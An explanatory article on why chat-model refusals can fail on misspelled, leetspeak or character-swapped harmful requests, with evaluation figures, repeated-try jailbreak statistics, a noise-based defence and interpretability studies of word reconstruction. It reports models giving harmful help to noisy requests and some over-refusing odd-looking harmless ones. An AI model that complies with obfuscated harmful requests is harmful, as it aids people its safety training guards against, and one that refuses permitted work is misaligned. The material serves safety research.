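# Why refusal breaks under input noise that leaves a model's understanding intact

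## What are refusal and input noise, and what does it mean for understanding to survive?

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer people's requests. Safety training also teaches it to decline some of them, and a reply that does so is a refusal. Input noise is a change to a request's surface form (typing errors, scrambled letters, odd characters, an unusual division into tokens) that leaves the intended meaning recoverable. Language models can read much noisy text, yet some comply with a garbled version of a harmful request that they would otherwise refuse. The noise must therefore have damaged their ability to refuse more than their ability to read.

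### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge and varied collection of writing. Most developers publish little about how they train their models. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

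Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests. Developers first show the model example requests with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then usually show it pairs of better and worse replies, and finally reward good answers that the model generates itself. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In Olmo 3, as in many recipes, the safety examples are mixed in with the chat and mathematics examples rather than used in a separate stage.

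Post-training is a small part of a model's training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of computing for the base model and about nine for everything after it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the post-training recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, or about half a percent.

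Small as it is, this later training changes behaviour sharply. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put a benchmark of harmful requests to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and counted the answers that gave substantive harmful help. The base model gave such help in 39.0 percent of cases. After supervised fine-tuning the figure was 3.0 percent, and in the finished instruction-following model 3.9 percent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore arrived in the first and simplest step. (The other 61 percent of the base model's answers need not have been refusals. Many base-model replies are of no use to anyone.)

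Developers can also add safety data earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that adding it between pretraining and fine-tuning made base models safer, and that the advantage remained after later training on general data. Models usually learn language first and what to refuse only afterwards, but training doesn't have to follow that order.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. CoCoNot contains 6,526 prompts that a model should not simply fulfil, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only 2,596 of them as raising safety concerns. The rest are incomplete, have no determinate answer, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as human. If noise makes a request unreadable, the model may ask the user to repeat it, and a careless evaluator will count that reply as a refusal.

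### From text to tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number, so the model never receives the letters themselves. The model then looks up a vector for each number. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method builds the vocabulary by splitting a large body of text into single bytes, then repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit and adding it to the vocabulary (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

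Frequent words therefore stay whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) gives an example using the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "Taking a ride on a boat" becomes one token per word, while "aboard a vessel" becomes "ab / oard / a / ves / sel". A misspelling turns a frequent word into a rare string. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Dr Smith is a doctor". The tokenizer of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, keeps "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct / ro", and the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do / ct / ro". A human reader can see that two letters are out of place, but the model gets different numbers. Nothing in those numbers connects "do / ct / ro" with "doctor", so the model has to have learned the connection.

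Because the merges run in a fixed order, a tokenizer always produces the same split for the same text, called the canonical tokenization. Other splits are possible. The vocabulary that contains "cat" also contains "c" and "at", so the word can be encoded as one token or two. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. An ordinary user cannot produce them by typing, but an experimenter can by feeding token numbers straight into the model, which changes the model's input without changing the text.

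### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are stacks of layers, about thirty in a small model, and each layer updates a vector at every token position. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Much of what the model has memorised seems to be stored in the feed-forward weights.

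The residual stream is the vector that passes up through the layers at one position. Each layer reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so information written early stays available unless something overwrites it. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) traces how a model rebuilds a word from its fragments, a process researchers call detokenization. For example, a tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un / h / appiness". Attention carries the first two fragments to the position of the last one, where the feed-forward blocks retrieve a representation of the whole word, which gradually comes to dominate the residual stream.

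The residual stream typically holds several thousand numbers, so its state is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed vector *d* with the same number of entries. The dot product *x · d* measures how far a state *x* lies along the direction, and adding *αd* to *x*, for some chosen strength *α*, pushes the state further that way. If the push changes the model's behaviour, the direction plays some causal part in that behaviour.

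A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's internal vectors, without changing them. Kaplan and colleagues took real words of two to four tokens, made nonsense words by shuffling the fragments, and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart from the vector at the last token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probe did little better than guessing in the first layers and reached 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. This shows that the information was present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos move internal vectors far enough to make a probe's predictions wrong without changing how the model interprets the user's intent.

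### Kinds of noise

Researchers classify noise in several ways. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) divides typos into insertions, deletions, substitutions and reorderings. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which starts from people's ability to read words with jumbled middles, classifies noise by operation (reordering, inserting or deleting) and by level (character, word or sentence). For studying refusal, the useful question is how each kind of noise changes the tokens. The table uses a phrase from Tsuji and colleagues' experiments, which give models a definition and ask for the word, in this case "cygnet".

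| Kind of noise | "a young swan" becomes | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | a youneg swan | The damaged word breaks into unfamiliar pieces |
| Scrambled letters | a yonug swan | The same, often in several words at once |
| Shuffled words | swan a young | Most tokens stay whole, in a new order |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | a young swan, with a Cyrillic "a" in "swan" | The text looks unchanged, but its tokens differ |
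| Changed token split | a / y / oung / swan | The text is identical, but its tokens differ |

The bottom row is a control. A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens, so a typo alone can't show which change did the harm. Tsuji and colleagues therefore pair each misspelled input ("a / you / neg / swan") with a correctly spelled one split into the same number of tokens. Word shuffling is another way to separate changes in the text from changes in the tokens. It reorders the words but mostly keeps each word's tokens, because byte-pair tokens do not normally cross the spaces between words.

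A small edit counts as noise here only if the original meaning remains recoverable. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "the number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 small models no longer chose the right answer. "Weak" is an ordinary token, but the edit had produced a different word. Whether the meaning is recoverable also depends on the model. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that larger models withstand typographical variation better than smaller ones but are still affected by it, so a sentence that one model can read despite its typos may be unreadable for another.

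Ciphers, translation and role play fall outside the definition of input noise, though safety researchers often test them alongside typos. For example, Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tests emojis and look-alike letters together with encoded text that the model must decode before following. Decoding is an extra task, and a model can fail at it for reasons unrelated to safety. How a model handles a translated request depends on how well it knows the other language and how much safety training it had in that language. Role play keeps the spelling but changes the situation the request describes. Noise doesn't change what the right reply is, which makes it informative to compare a model's replies to the clean and garbled requests.

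### Two measurements

The asymmetry occurs when noise leaves understanding largely intact but makes refusal less likely. Establishing it requires measuring both understanding and refusal on clean and noisy text.

For understanding, the simplest method is to set questions with known answers and see how many the model still gets right. Altıntaş and colleagues express the loss as a relative drop,

(accuracy on clean text − accuracy on noisy text) / accuracy on clean text,

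so that 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Yu and colleagues add more direct tests, in which the model must restore the original text, summarise it or translate it. For refusal, one counts how often the model declines harmful requests in each form.

For example, suppose noise lowers the number of harmless questions a model answers correctly from 90 of 100 to 86, a relative drop of about 0.04, and the number of harmful requests it refuses from 95 of 100 to 70, a relative drop of about 0.26. These figures suggest that noise damages refusal more than understanding, but the model's replies might contradict that. If 20 of the 25 requests that the model stopped refusing drew an answer to some other, innocent question, then the model misread those 20, and at most five show a real failure of refusal. Harmful requests may be longer than the test questions or use rarer words, so a good score on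 the questions does not guarantee that the model understood the requests.

A count of refusals alone therefore cannot show whether a model still understands a request. When the model doesn't refuse, the result may be harmful compliance, in which it understands the request and gives usable help, or comprehension failure, in which it misreads the request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately for this reason, and Maddula distinguishes four possible outcomes. Harmful compliance is the stronger evidence that understanding survived, since a model can hardly give relevant help with a request it misread.

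Counting only harmful replies can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to take a model's confusion for restraint. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech in Bangla, reports that models appeared to produce less derogatory language when stray spaces broke up the input. But their comprehension had fallen by almost 13 percentage points, to 76 percent, and inspection showed that they were confused. The study calls this a "containment mirage". A short refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the harm or may decline anything that looks strange. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the model on harmless requests with the same noise.

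Four explanations could account for the asymmetry where it appears. The first is that pretraining text is full of misspellings, while the much smaller set of safety examples may be mostly clean, so a model learns to read noisy text without learning to refuse noisy requests. If so, adding noisy examples to safety training should fix the problem. The second is that noise weakens refusal by splitting words into unfamiliar tokens, in which case re-splitting a request should weaken refusal even if every letter stays the same. The third is that safety training is shallow. Latif and colleagues cite earlier evidence that its effect can be concentrated in the opening tokens of a reply, in which case disturbing the first few words would be enough to make the rest of the refusal disappear. The fourth is that a model may recognize harm in one part of its processing and decide to refuse in another, so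 noise could weaken the signal to refuse while the recognition of harm remains. More than one of these may be true at once, since safety training on clean text alone could give a model a refusal signal that depends on familiar tokens.

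## How large is the asymmetry, and when does it appear?

Measurements only partly support the assumption behind all four explanations, that noise weakens refusal while leaving the request readable. In the most detailed recent evaluation, models gave harmful help less often for noisy requests than for clean ones, largely because small models could not read the noisy ones. Other experiments found more harmful help under noise, but the increase was usually a few percentage points, and it was large only after many tries at the same request.

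### Seven versions of the same requests

Maddula's October 2026 evaluation starts with 300 harmful requests that a language model wrote for it, 50 in each of six categories such as fraud and harassment. A script then made six altered versions of each request, for a total of 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five small open models answered each prompt once, giving 10,500 replies. The models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Mistral 7B, where the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

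The alterations vary widely in severity. One puts the request inside a question with emojis around it and leaves the spelling alone. Another inserts invisible characters. A third swaps many Latin letters for Cyrillic look-alikes. The leetspeak version replaces letters with digits, so "a young swan" would become "4 y0ung 5w4n", and a hybrid version adds further changes to the leetspeak. The encoded version goes beyond noise but is a useful example of text that most small models cannot read.

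A simple rule labelled empty replies and short stock refusals. A much larger model, which also saw the original requests, sorted the rest into harmful compliance, comprehension failures and safe responses, in which the tested model understood the request but gave no usable help. The remaining replies, less than half a percent, were too garbled to classify. The last column of the table is recalculated from Maddula's counts after leaving out comprehension failures and unclassifiable replies.

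| Version | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Harmful compliance among understood requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 22.9% (343 of 1,496) |
| Emoji question | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 20.3% (304 of 1,498) |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 17.3% (258 of 1,490) |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 18.1% (253 of 1,398) |
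| Leetspeak | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 3.8% (36 of 942) |
| Hybrid | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 3.7% (36 of 972) |
| Encoded text | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 0.4% (2 of 496) |

Harmful compliance is the share of requests the model understands multiplied by the share of those it complies with. For leetspeak, that is 0.628 × 0.038, or about 2.4 percent. If leetspeak had impaired understanding but left refusal untouched, the second share would have stayed near 0.23, and harmful compliance would have been about 14 percent. The asymmetry requires the second share to rise, but in these pooled figures none of the six alterations weakened refusal.

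In one misreading, Mistral 7B took the leetspeak spelling of "step-by-step" for the dimensions of an image, 573 by 573 pixels. In other replies, it claimed to have decoded the encoded requests, then supplied a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Of the 343 requests that drew harmful help when written normally, 242 drew a misreading in leetspeak and only 67 drew a safe response. An evaluator who counted only harmful replies would have recorded a 90 percent improvement in safety.

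### One model behind most of the numbers

Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful replies. It helped with 91 percent of the clean requests, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. It also misread 84 percent of the leetspeak, the most of the five models, so it supplied at most a twentieth of the understood replies on leetspeak, compared with a fifth on clean text. Holding the mix of models at its clean-text proportions raises harmful compliance among understood leetspeak requests from 3.8 percent to between 12 and 15 percent. That is still well under 22.9 percent, but a good part of the apparent caution comes from the near-absence of the least cautious model.

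The other four models together gave harmful help in 70 of 1,200 clean cases, in 77 with look-alike letters and in 11 with leetspeak. Gemma 2 9B is the most informative of them because it could read nearly everything. It misread only 3 percent of the leetspeak requests, yet its harmful compliance fell from 12.00 percent to 2.33 percent. With the emoji question, it misread nothing and its harmful compliance fell to 0.33 percent. This model reversed the asymmetry, refusing the altered requests more firmly than the clean ones.

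Only Mistral 7B showed a statistically significant rise under any alteration, from 91.00 percent to 98.67 percent with the emoji question, and it misread none of those requests. This result meets the definition of the asymmetry, but it provides little evidence about damaged spelling because the alteration left every word intact and also rephrased the request as a question.

The pooled rates hide some changes in both directions. With look-alike letters, 46 requests that had not drawn harmful help in clean form received harmful replies, making them candidates for the asymmetry, while 82 replies went from harmful to safe. Each model answered each prompt only once, and models choose their words partly at random, so asking the clean question again would also have changed some answers. Maddula's design cannot separate the effect of the letters from this random variation.

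It also lacks the harmless requests that would show whether Gemma 2 9B detected the harm or refuses anything that looks unusual. There is some evidence that other models do the latter. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) measures over-refusal in models that take images as well as text. Most of its small changes to the image or the wording raised the refusal rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, and a noisy background alone raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70 to 82 percent.

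Errors in Maddula's labels may bias the result in either direction. The rule counted the requests behind 1,687 short refusals as understood, though the models may not have understood some of them. On the other hand, a human annotator checked 29 replies that the judge had labelled comprehension failures on the leetspeak, hybrid and encoded versions. The annotator agreed about 19, but thought six were safe responses and two were harmful compliance. If those proportions held for all 547 leetspeak failures, harmful compliance among understood requests would be nearer 7 percent than 4. Twenty-nine replies are too few for a reliable estimate, but an error of that size would not overturn the comparison with clean text. All the models ran in compressed versions, which may have understood the requests less well than the originals would.

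### Misspelling by itself

Maddula's alterations are mostly heavier or stranger than ordinary bad typing. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) includes a condition that is closer to it. The benchmark has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and its developers rewrote each in 20 ways, including one that added misspellings. They counted a reply as fulfilment only if it contained material that directly helped with the request. They counted every other reply as a refusal, including nonsense and replies that only repeated the question. They ran this part of the test on eight models.

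| Model | Fulfilled, clean | Fulfilled, misspelled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 30% | +12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 30% | +8 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 69% | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 69% | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 33% | −2 |

The average change is a little over three points. With 440 requests, the standard error is roughly three points, so the rises for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B look real, the one for GPT-4o is doubtful, and the rest amount to no change. The rises are better evidence than the falls, since a fall might reflect either refusal or confusion. So misspelling alone produces the asymmetry in at least two small models, on single tries.

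The asymmetry is not large, and models also respond to much milder changes than noise. Rephrasing the same requests as correctly spelled questions changed the eight models' fulfilment rates by between −13 and +2 points. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) found that slight changes to the prompt produced statistically significant shifts in every model it tested, and that the size of the shift varied with the method of safety training. Some of the apparent effect of noise is therefore sensitivity to any change in wording. This also makes Maddula's figures harder to interpret, because two of the milder alterations there turned instructions into questions.

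The categories in SORRY-Bench range from serious crime to unqualified legal advice, so a fulfilled request may be grave or fairly trivial. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Small chances, many tries

Research papers often describe noise as breaking a model's safety training, and some of them report very high failure rates. Those rates usually describe a series of attempts at the same request. If a model lapses with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in *n* tries is

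1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a lapse rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one lapse in 25 tries is 22 percent, since 0.99²⁵ is about 0.78. At a rate of 3 percent, the chance is 53 percent. If noise raises the rate from 1 to 3 percent, it changes two replies in a hundred on a single try, which most evaluations would have trouble detecting, but it adds 31 points over 25 tries. A model may therefore refuse 97 percent of noisy requests and still appear, in a table of 25-try results, to have lost its ability to refuse.

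The size of the asymmetry depends as much on the comparison as on the number of tries. With a 1 percent lapse rate on clean text, the chance of at least one lapse is 53 percent over 25 noisy tries and 1 percent on one clean try. If the clean request also gets 25 tries, its chance rises to 22 percent. Noise therefore accounts for 31 points of the original 52-point gap, and repeated asking accounts for the other 21.

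Two studies from 2024 disagree about how much noise increases harmful compliance when noisy and clean requests get the same number of tries. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found gains of about 11 to 21 points for safety-trained models when comparing 25 noisy tries with a single clean reply generated without randomness, but mostly no gain when the clean request also had 25 randomly sampled replies. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that noise produced clearly more harmful compliance than the same number of repeated clean requests. The studies used different models and different criteria for success, and either difference might explain the conflict. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

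Considered alone, a gain of 11 to 21 points could come from a lapse rate of only 0.5% to 1% per try, assuming that the starting point is zero, every request has the same lapse rate, and one lapse is enough.

Such a gain would also not prove that noise weakens refusal on average. A model that always picks its most likely reply gives the same answer to the same text every time, so only altering the text can produce a different answer. If half of the altered versions made refusal slightly firmer and the other half made it slightly weaker, the average lapse rate could stay the same, yet an experiment that records the worst of 25 replies would find failures that a single clean reply would not. Under the four explanations set out earlier, noise would instead make compliance more likely on average. Telling the two apart requires the average lapse rate per try on clean and noisy text, with the same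 number of replies to each. SORRY-Bench comes closer to supplying that than the studies of repeated tries do, and it found a shift towards compliance in some models and none in others.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same lapse rate, but Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that rates differ widely between requests. If ten requests all have a rate of 1 percent, each has a 22 percent chance of drawing a lapse over 25 tries. If one has a rate of 10 percent and the other nine have a rate of zero, the average is still 1 percent, but the expected share of requests with a lapse is only about 9 percent. Using one average rate in the formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, which is generally too high.

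Small failure rates matter to a developer even when nobody is deliberately retrying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may behave well throughout a small test and fail once it is answering billions of requests. A lapse rate of one in a thousand would most likely not show up in a test of 100 requests, but would produce about a thousand lapses per million. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's probability of failure and use the largest values to forecast what will happen at up to a thousand times the test's volume. Typing errors are common in ordinary use, so a rise in the lapse rate of even a fraction of a percentage point would matter at that scale, but none of the noise evaluations described here is large enough to detect one.

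### Noise that restores refusal

Random characters can also make a model safer. Some harmful prompts include a string of characters that a search program has chosen to suppress refusal in a particular model. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing a tenth of the characters in such a string could bring its success rate below 1 percent.

They built a defence on this. The system makes several copies of whatever prompt arrives and changes some characters at random in each copy. The model answers all the copies, a checking function decides which answers are harmful, and the user receives an answer from the majority side. If each noisy copy has probability *α* of producing a safe answer, and the copies are independent, the probability that an odd number *N* of copies yields a safe result is the binomial sum

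Σ C(*N*, *t*) *αᵗ*(1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for *t* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*.

With *α* at 0.8 and five copies, a majority vote refuses 94 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five answers is harmful is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A lapse rate of 20 percent is therefore tolerable under a majority vote but far too high when someone can try repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. A claim that noise helps or hurts safety is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment combined the replies.

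The result is compatible with noise weakening refusal elsewhere, because the noise damages a different part of the prompt. Ordinary language is redundant, so a reader can recover "swan" from "swna". A string that a program has tuned character by character lacks this redundancy. Noise therefore stops the string from suppressing refusal, while the request stays legible enough for the model to recognise and decline. A plain request has no added string, so any harm from the noise is to the words of the request itself.

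The defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks by an amount that Robey and colleagues describe as small but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes can distort normal questions so much that the protected model no longer understands them, and proposes transformations that preserve meaning instead. A defence that adds noise therefore has to add less than the amount that would stop the model from understanding the request.

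### Light, heavy and unreadable noise

These results are easier to interpret when separated into three noise regimes. Under light noise, the model understands almost every request, so any change in its willingness to refuse directly changes the number of harmful replies. Under heavy but readable noise, it fails to understand a substantial share of requests, so the number reflects both lost understanding and changes in refusal. Under unreadable noise, the model almost never complies with harmful requests, regardless of any change in refusal, because it can't recover what the user asked for.

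In the middle regime, the share of all harmful requests that a model complies with can mislead, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model understands all clean requests and complies with 5 percent of the harmful ones, and noise then cuts understanding to 70 percent. The overall rate of harmful compliance would rise only if compliance among understood requests exceeded 7.1 percent, since 0.7 × 7.1 is about 5. An increase from 5 to 7 percent would be a real asymmetry, yet the overall rate would fall slightly, which would look like an improvement in safety. If compliance among understood requests rose to 15 percent, the overall rate would roughly double to 10.5 percent. If more noise then cut understanding to 5 percent, the overall rate would fall below 1 percent even though refusal was just as weak as before.

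Where the borders lie depends on the model as well as the text. Maddula gave every model the same leetspeak requests. Gemma 2 9B misread 3 percent of them, Gemma 3 4B 16 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 37 percent, Llama 3.2 3B 42 percent and Mistral 7B 84 percent. The same text was therefore only lightly noisy for Gemma 2 9B but close to unreadable for Mistral 7B. Maddula also tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and reported it separately because its settings changed partway through. It misread 4 percent of the leetspeak requests, and its harmful compliance went from 3 replies in 300 on clean text to 5 in 300, a difference that could easily be chance.

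A more capable model could therefore show the asymmetry where a weaker one shows only confusion. The encoded conditions in *SORRY-Bench* provide some evidence for this. Seven of the eight models mostly produced nonsense on all four encodings, and their fulfilment rates fell by 14 points or more. GPT-4o's rates fell on two of the encodings but rose by 12 and 16 points on the other two, probably because it could decode those and the other models could not. Its better reading alone meant that it had to judge requests the other models could not understand, and its training did not always lead it to refuse them.

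The problem doesn't necessarily grow with ability, because a more capable model may read noisy text better but also carry its refusals over to it more reliably. Gemma 2 9B had both advantages in Maddula's test. Llama 3 70B gained one point from misspelling, while the 8B version gained eight. Size doesn't guarantee that a model reads noisy text well, either. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated human typing errors on keyboards for different languages and found noticeable losses on ordinary tasks in both small and large models. It also found that instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but might leave models more vulnerable to typos. Even realistic typos can therefore take a model some way out of the light regime.

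The Bangla study shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour alone which regime a model is in. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* asked five models to explain 53 slurs and recorded whether they repeated the offensive word. Adding stray spaces to the word reduced repetition from 92.83 percent to 68.68 percent. That drop turned out to be due to confusion, though the English results complicate this reading a little. In English, the spaces reduced repetition much further, to 45.28 percent, but comprehension held up better than in Bangla, at about 88 percent, so lost understanding can't explain the whole drop. Perhaps a broken-up word is harder to copy, even for a model that knows what it means. Because the study measures the repetition of slurs and not help with harmful requests, it can help interpret results from noisy inputs but doesn't estimate the asymmetry.

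### Current frontier models

Most of the evidence comes from small open models or from commercial models of 2024, and recent company reports add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message) and to 99.53 percent with the instructions used on the company's chat site. The results for these requests include no separate figure for misspelled or otherwise noisy versions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safeguards by any means, so this claim covers far more than noise, and the contribution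 of noise can't be determined from it.

The clean-text rates indicate what a test with misspelled requests would need. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.73 points for the model without a system prompt and 0.08 points for the chat site. A 12-point rise in harmful replies, as in Gemma 7B, would be obvious in either setting. A one-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance without a system prompt but easy to see on the chat site, where it would roughly triple the number of harmful replies. The test would also need harmless requests with the same misspellings. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the clean harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34 percent on the chat site, so even a modest tendency to decline odd-looking text would stand out.

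## How does a model still read garbled text?

Experiments on smaller open models suggest roughly how a model recovers the meaning of a misspelled word, such as the last word in "Dr Smith is a doctro", though nobody has published a trace of this example. In the first few layers, attention combines "doct" and "ro", and the feed-forward blocks turn the pair into something close to the vector for "doctor". If the letters could fit several words, later layers can use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. The evidence is good for the early steps and more mixed for the use of context.

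### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

Kaplan and colleagues tested the early steps by splitting words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats" into "ca / ts". They fed the pieces to Llama 2 7B after the text that originally preceded the word and recorded the vector at the last piece after every layer. They then used a technique called the logit lens to find the vocabulary token whose vector was closest to each recorded vector. If that token was "cats", they counted the word as recovered.

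At layer 15 of 32, the model had recovered more than 80 percent of the split words, and it recovered 93.2 percent in at least one layer. It recovered far fewer words with typos, which the researchers made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. Recovery of these words peaked at about 40 percent, again around layer 15, and 66 percent were recovered in at least one layer.

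Llama 2 may misunderstand fewer than a third of misspelled words, because the test counts only one answer as correct. A vector closest to "doctors" would count as a failure even though it preserves most of the meaning. A match also doesn't prove that the model uses the recovered word, since later layers might ignore it.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the rebuilt word by removing it. They split words such as "eating" into "eat / ing" and deleted the feed-forward updates that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in only about 5 percent of layers. Recovery fell from 85 percent to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random updates made little difference. They then split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 41 percent when they deleted the updates that carried the country's name,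 and to 74 percent when they deleted random ones. The model therefore relies heavily on the rebuilt word, but 41 percent is still far better than guessing, so some information about the country must reach the answer in other ways.

The logit lens can't be used for the many words that have no token of their own. For these, Kaplan and colleagues pasted the vector from the word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 could repeat 77.4 percent of the words using a vector from at least one layer. It failed at every layer for the rest, so it may have to process those words as separate pieces. Models also seem to rebuild words gradually. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that they tend to assemble the beginning of a word, piece by piece, before they represent the whole.

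### Pasting one word's activations into another

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to locate the start of this process. The experimenter copies an internal vector from one run of a model, pastes it into the same place in a second run of that model, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's result moves towards the first run's, the vector carried some of the information that made the two runs differ.

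They used pairs such as "po / or" and "err / or". Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly, even though both end in the same token. To score each result, Busigin and Pinter compared the vector at the last piece, near the top of the network, with the one that the unsplit word produces there. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In these pairs, the successful runs scored about 0.95 against their own word, while the failing runs scored about 0.43 against that same word. Copying the output of attention in layer 1 from the successful run closed 53 percent of this gap, which corresponds to a score of about 0.71. No other single component had as large an effect. (The layers are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is the second.)

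Attention carries information forward in any text, so the effect might not have come from rebuilding words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter made the same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2 percent of the gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure.

Pairs that share their first token, such as "fo / lder" and "fo / od", isolate the feed-forward block's contribution. Copying the attention output now closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention carried nearly the same information from "fo" in both runs. Copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53 percent. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward block combines it with the current token.

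Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The depth of these stages depended on how a model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention the distance between two tokens, did most of this processing in one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten.

The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward block does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter found that the quality of the rebuilt word improved smoothly as they scaled the block's output up from zero, and concluded that the block doesn't perform a discrete lookup. The test seems too weak for that conclusion, since scaling the result of a lookup could also produce a smooth change. Either account would explain how a model reads a broken word.

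Because the model does this work so early, a probe can predict whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter report the probe's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For Llama 2 7B, a probe at layer 2 reached 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 on words in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the test used only the best and worst fifths of the splits and left out the harder cases in between.

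Llama 2 reads "ad / vanced" as "advanced" and predicts a word like "technology" next, but it fails on "advance / d". There it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". These experiments used only correctly spelled words, so they show how a model handles unfamiliar pieces but not how it handles wrong letters.

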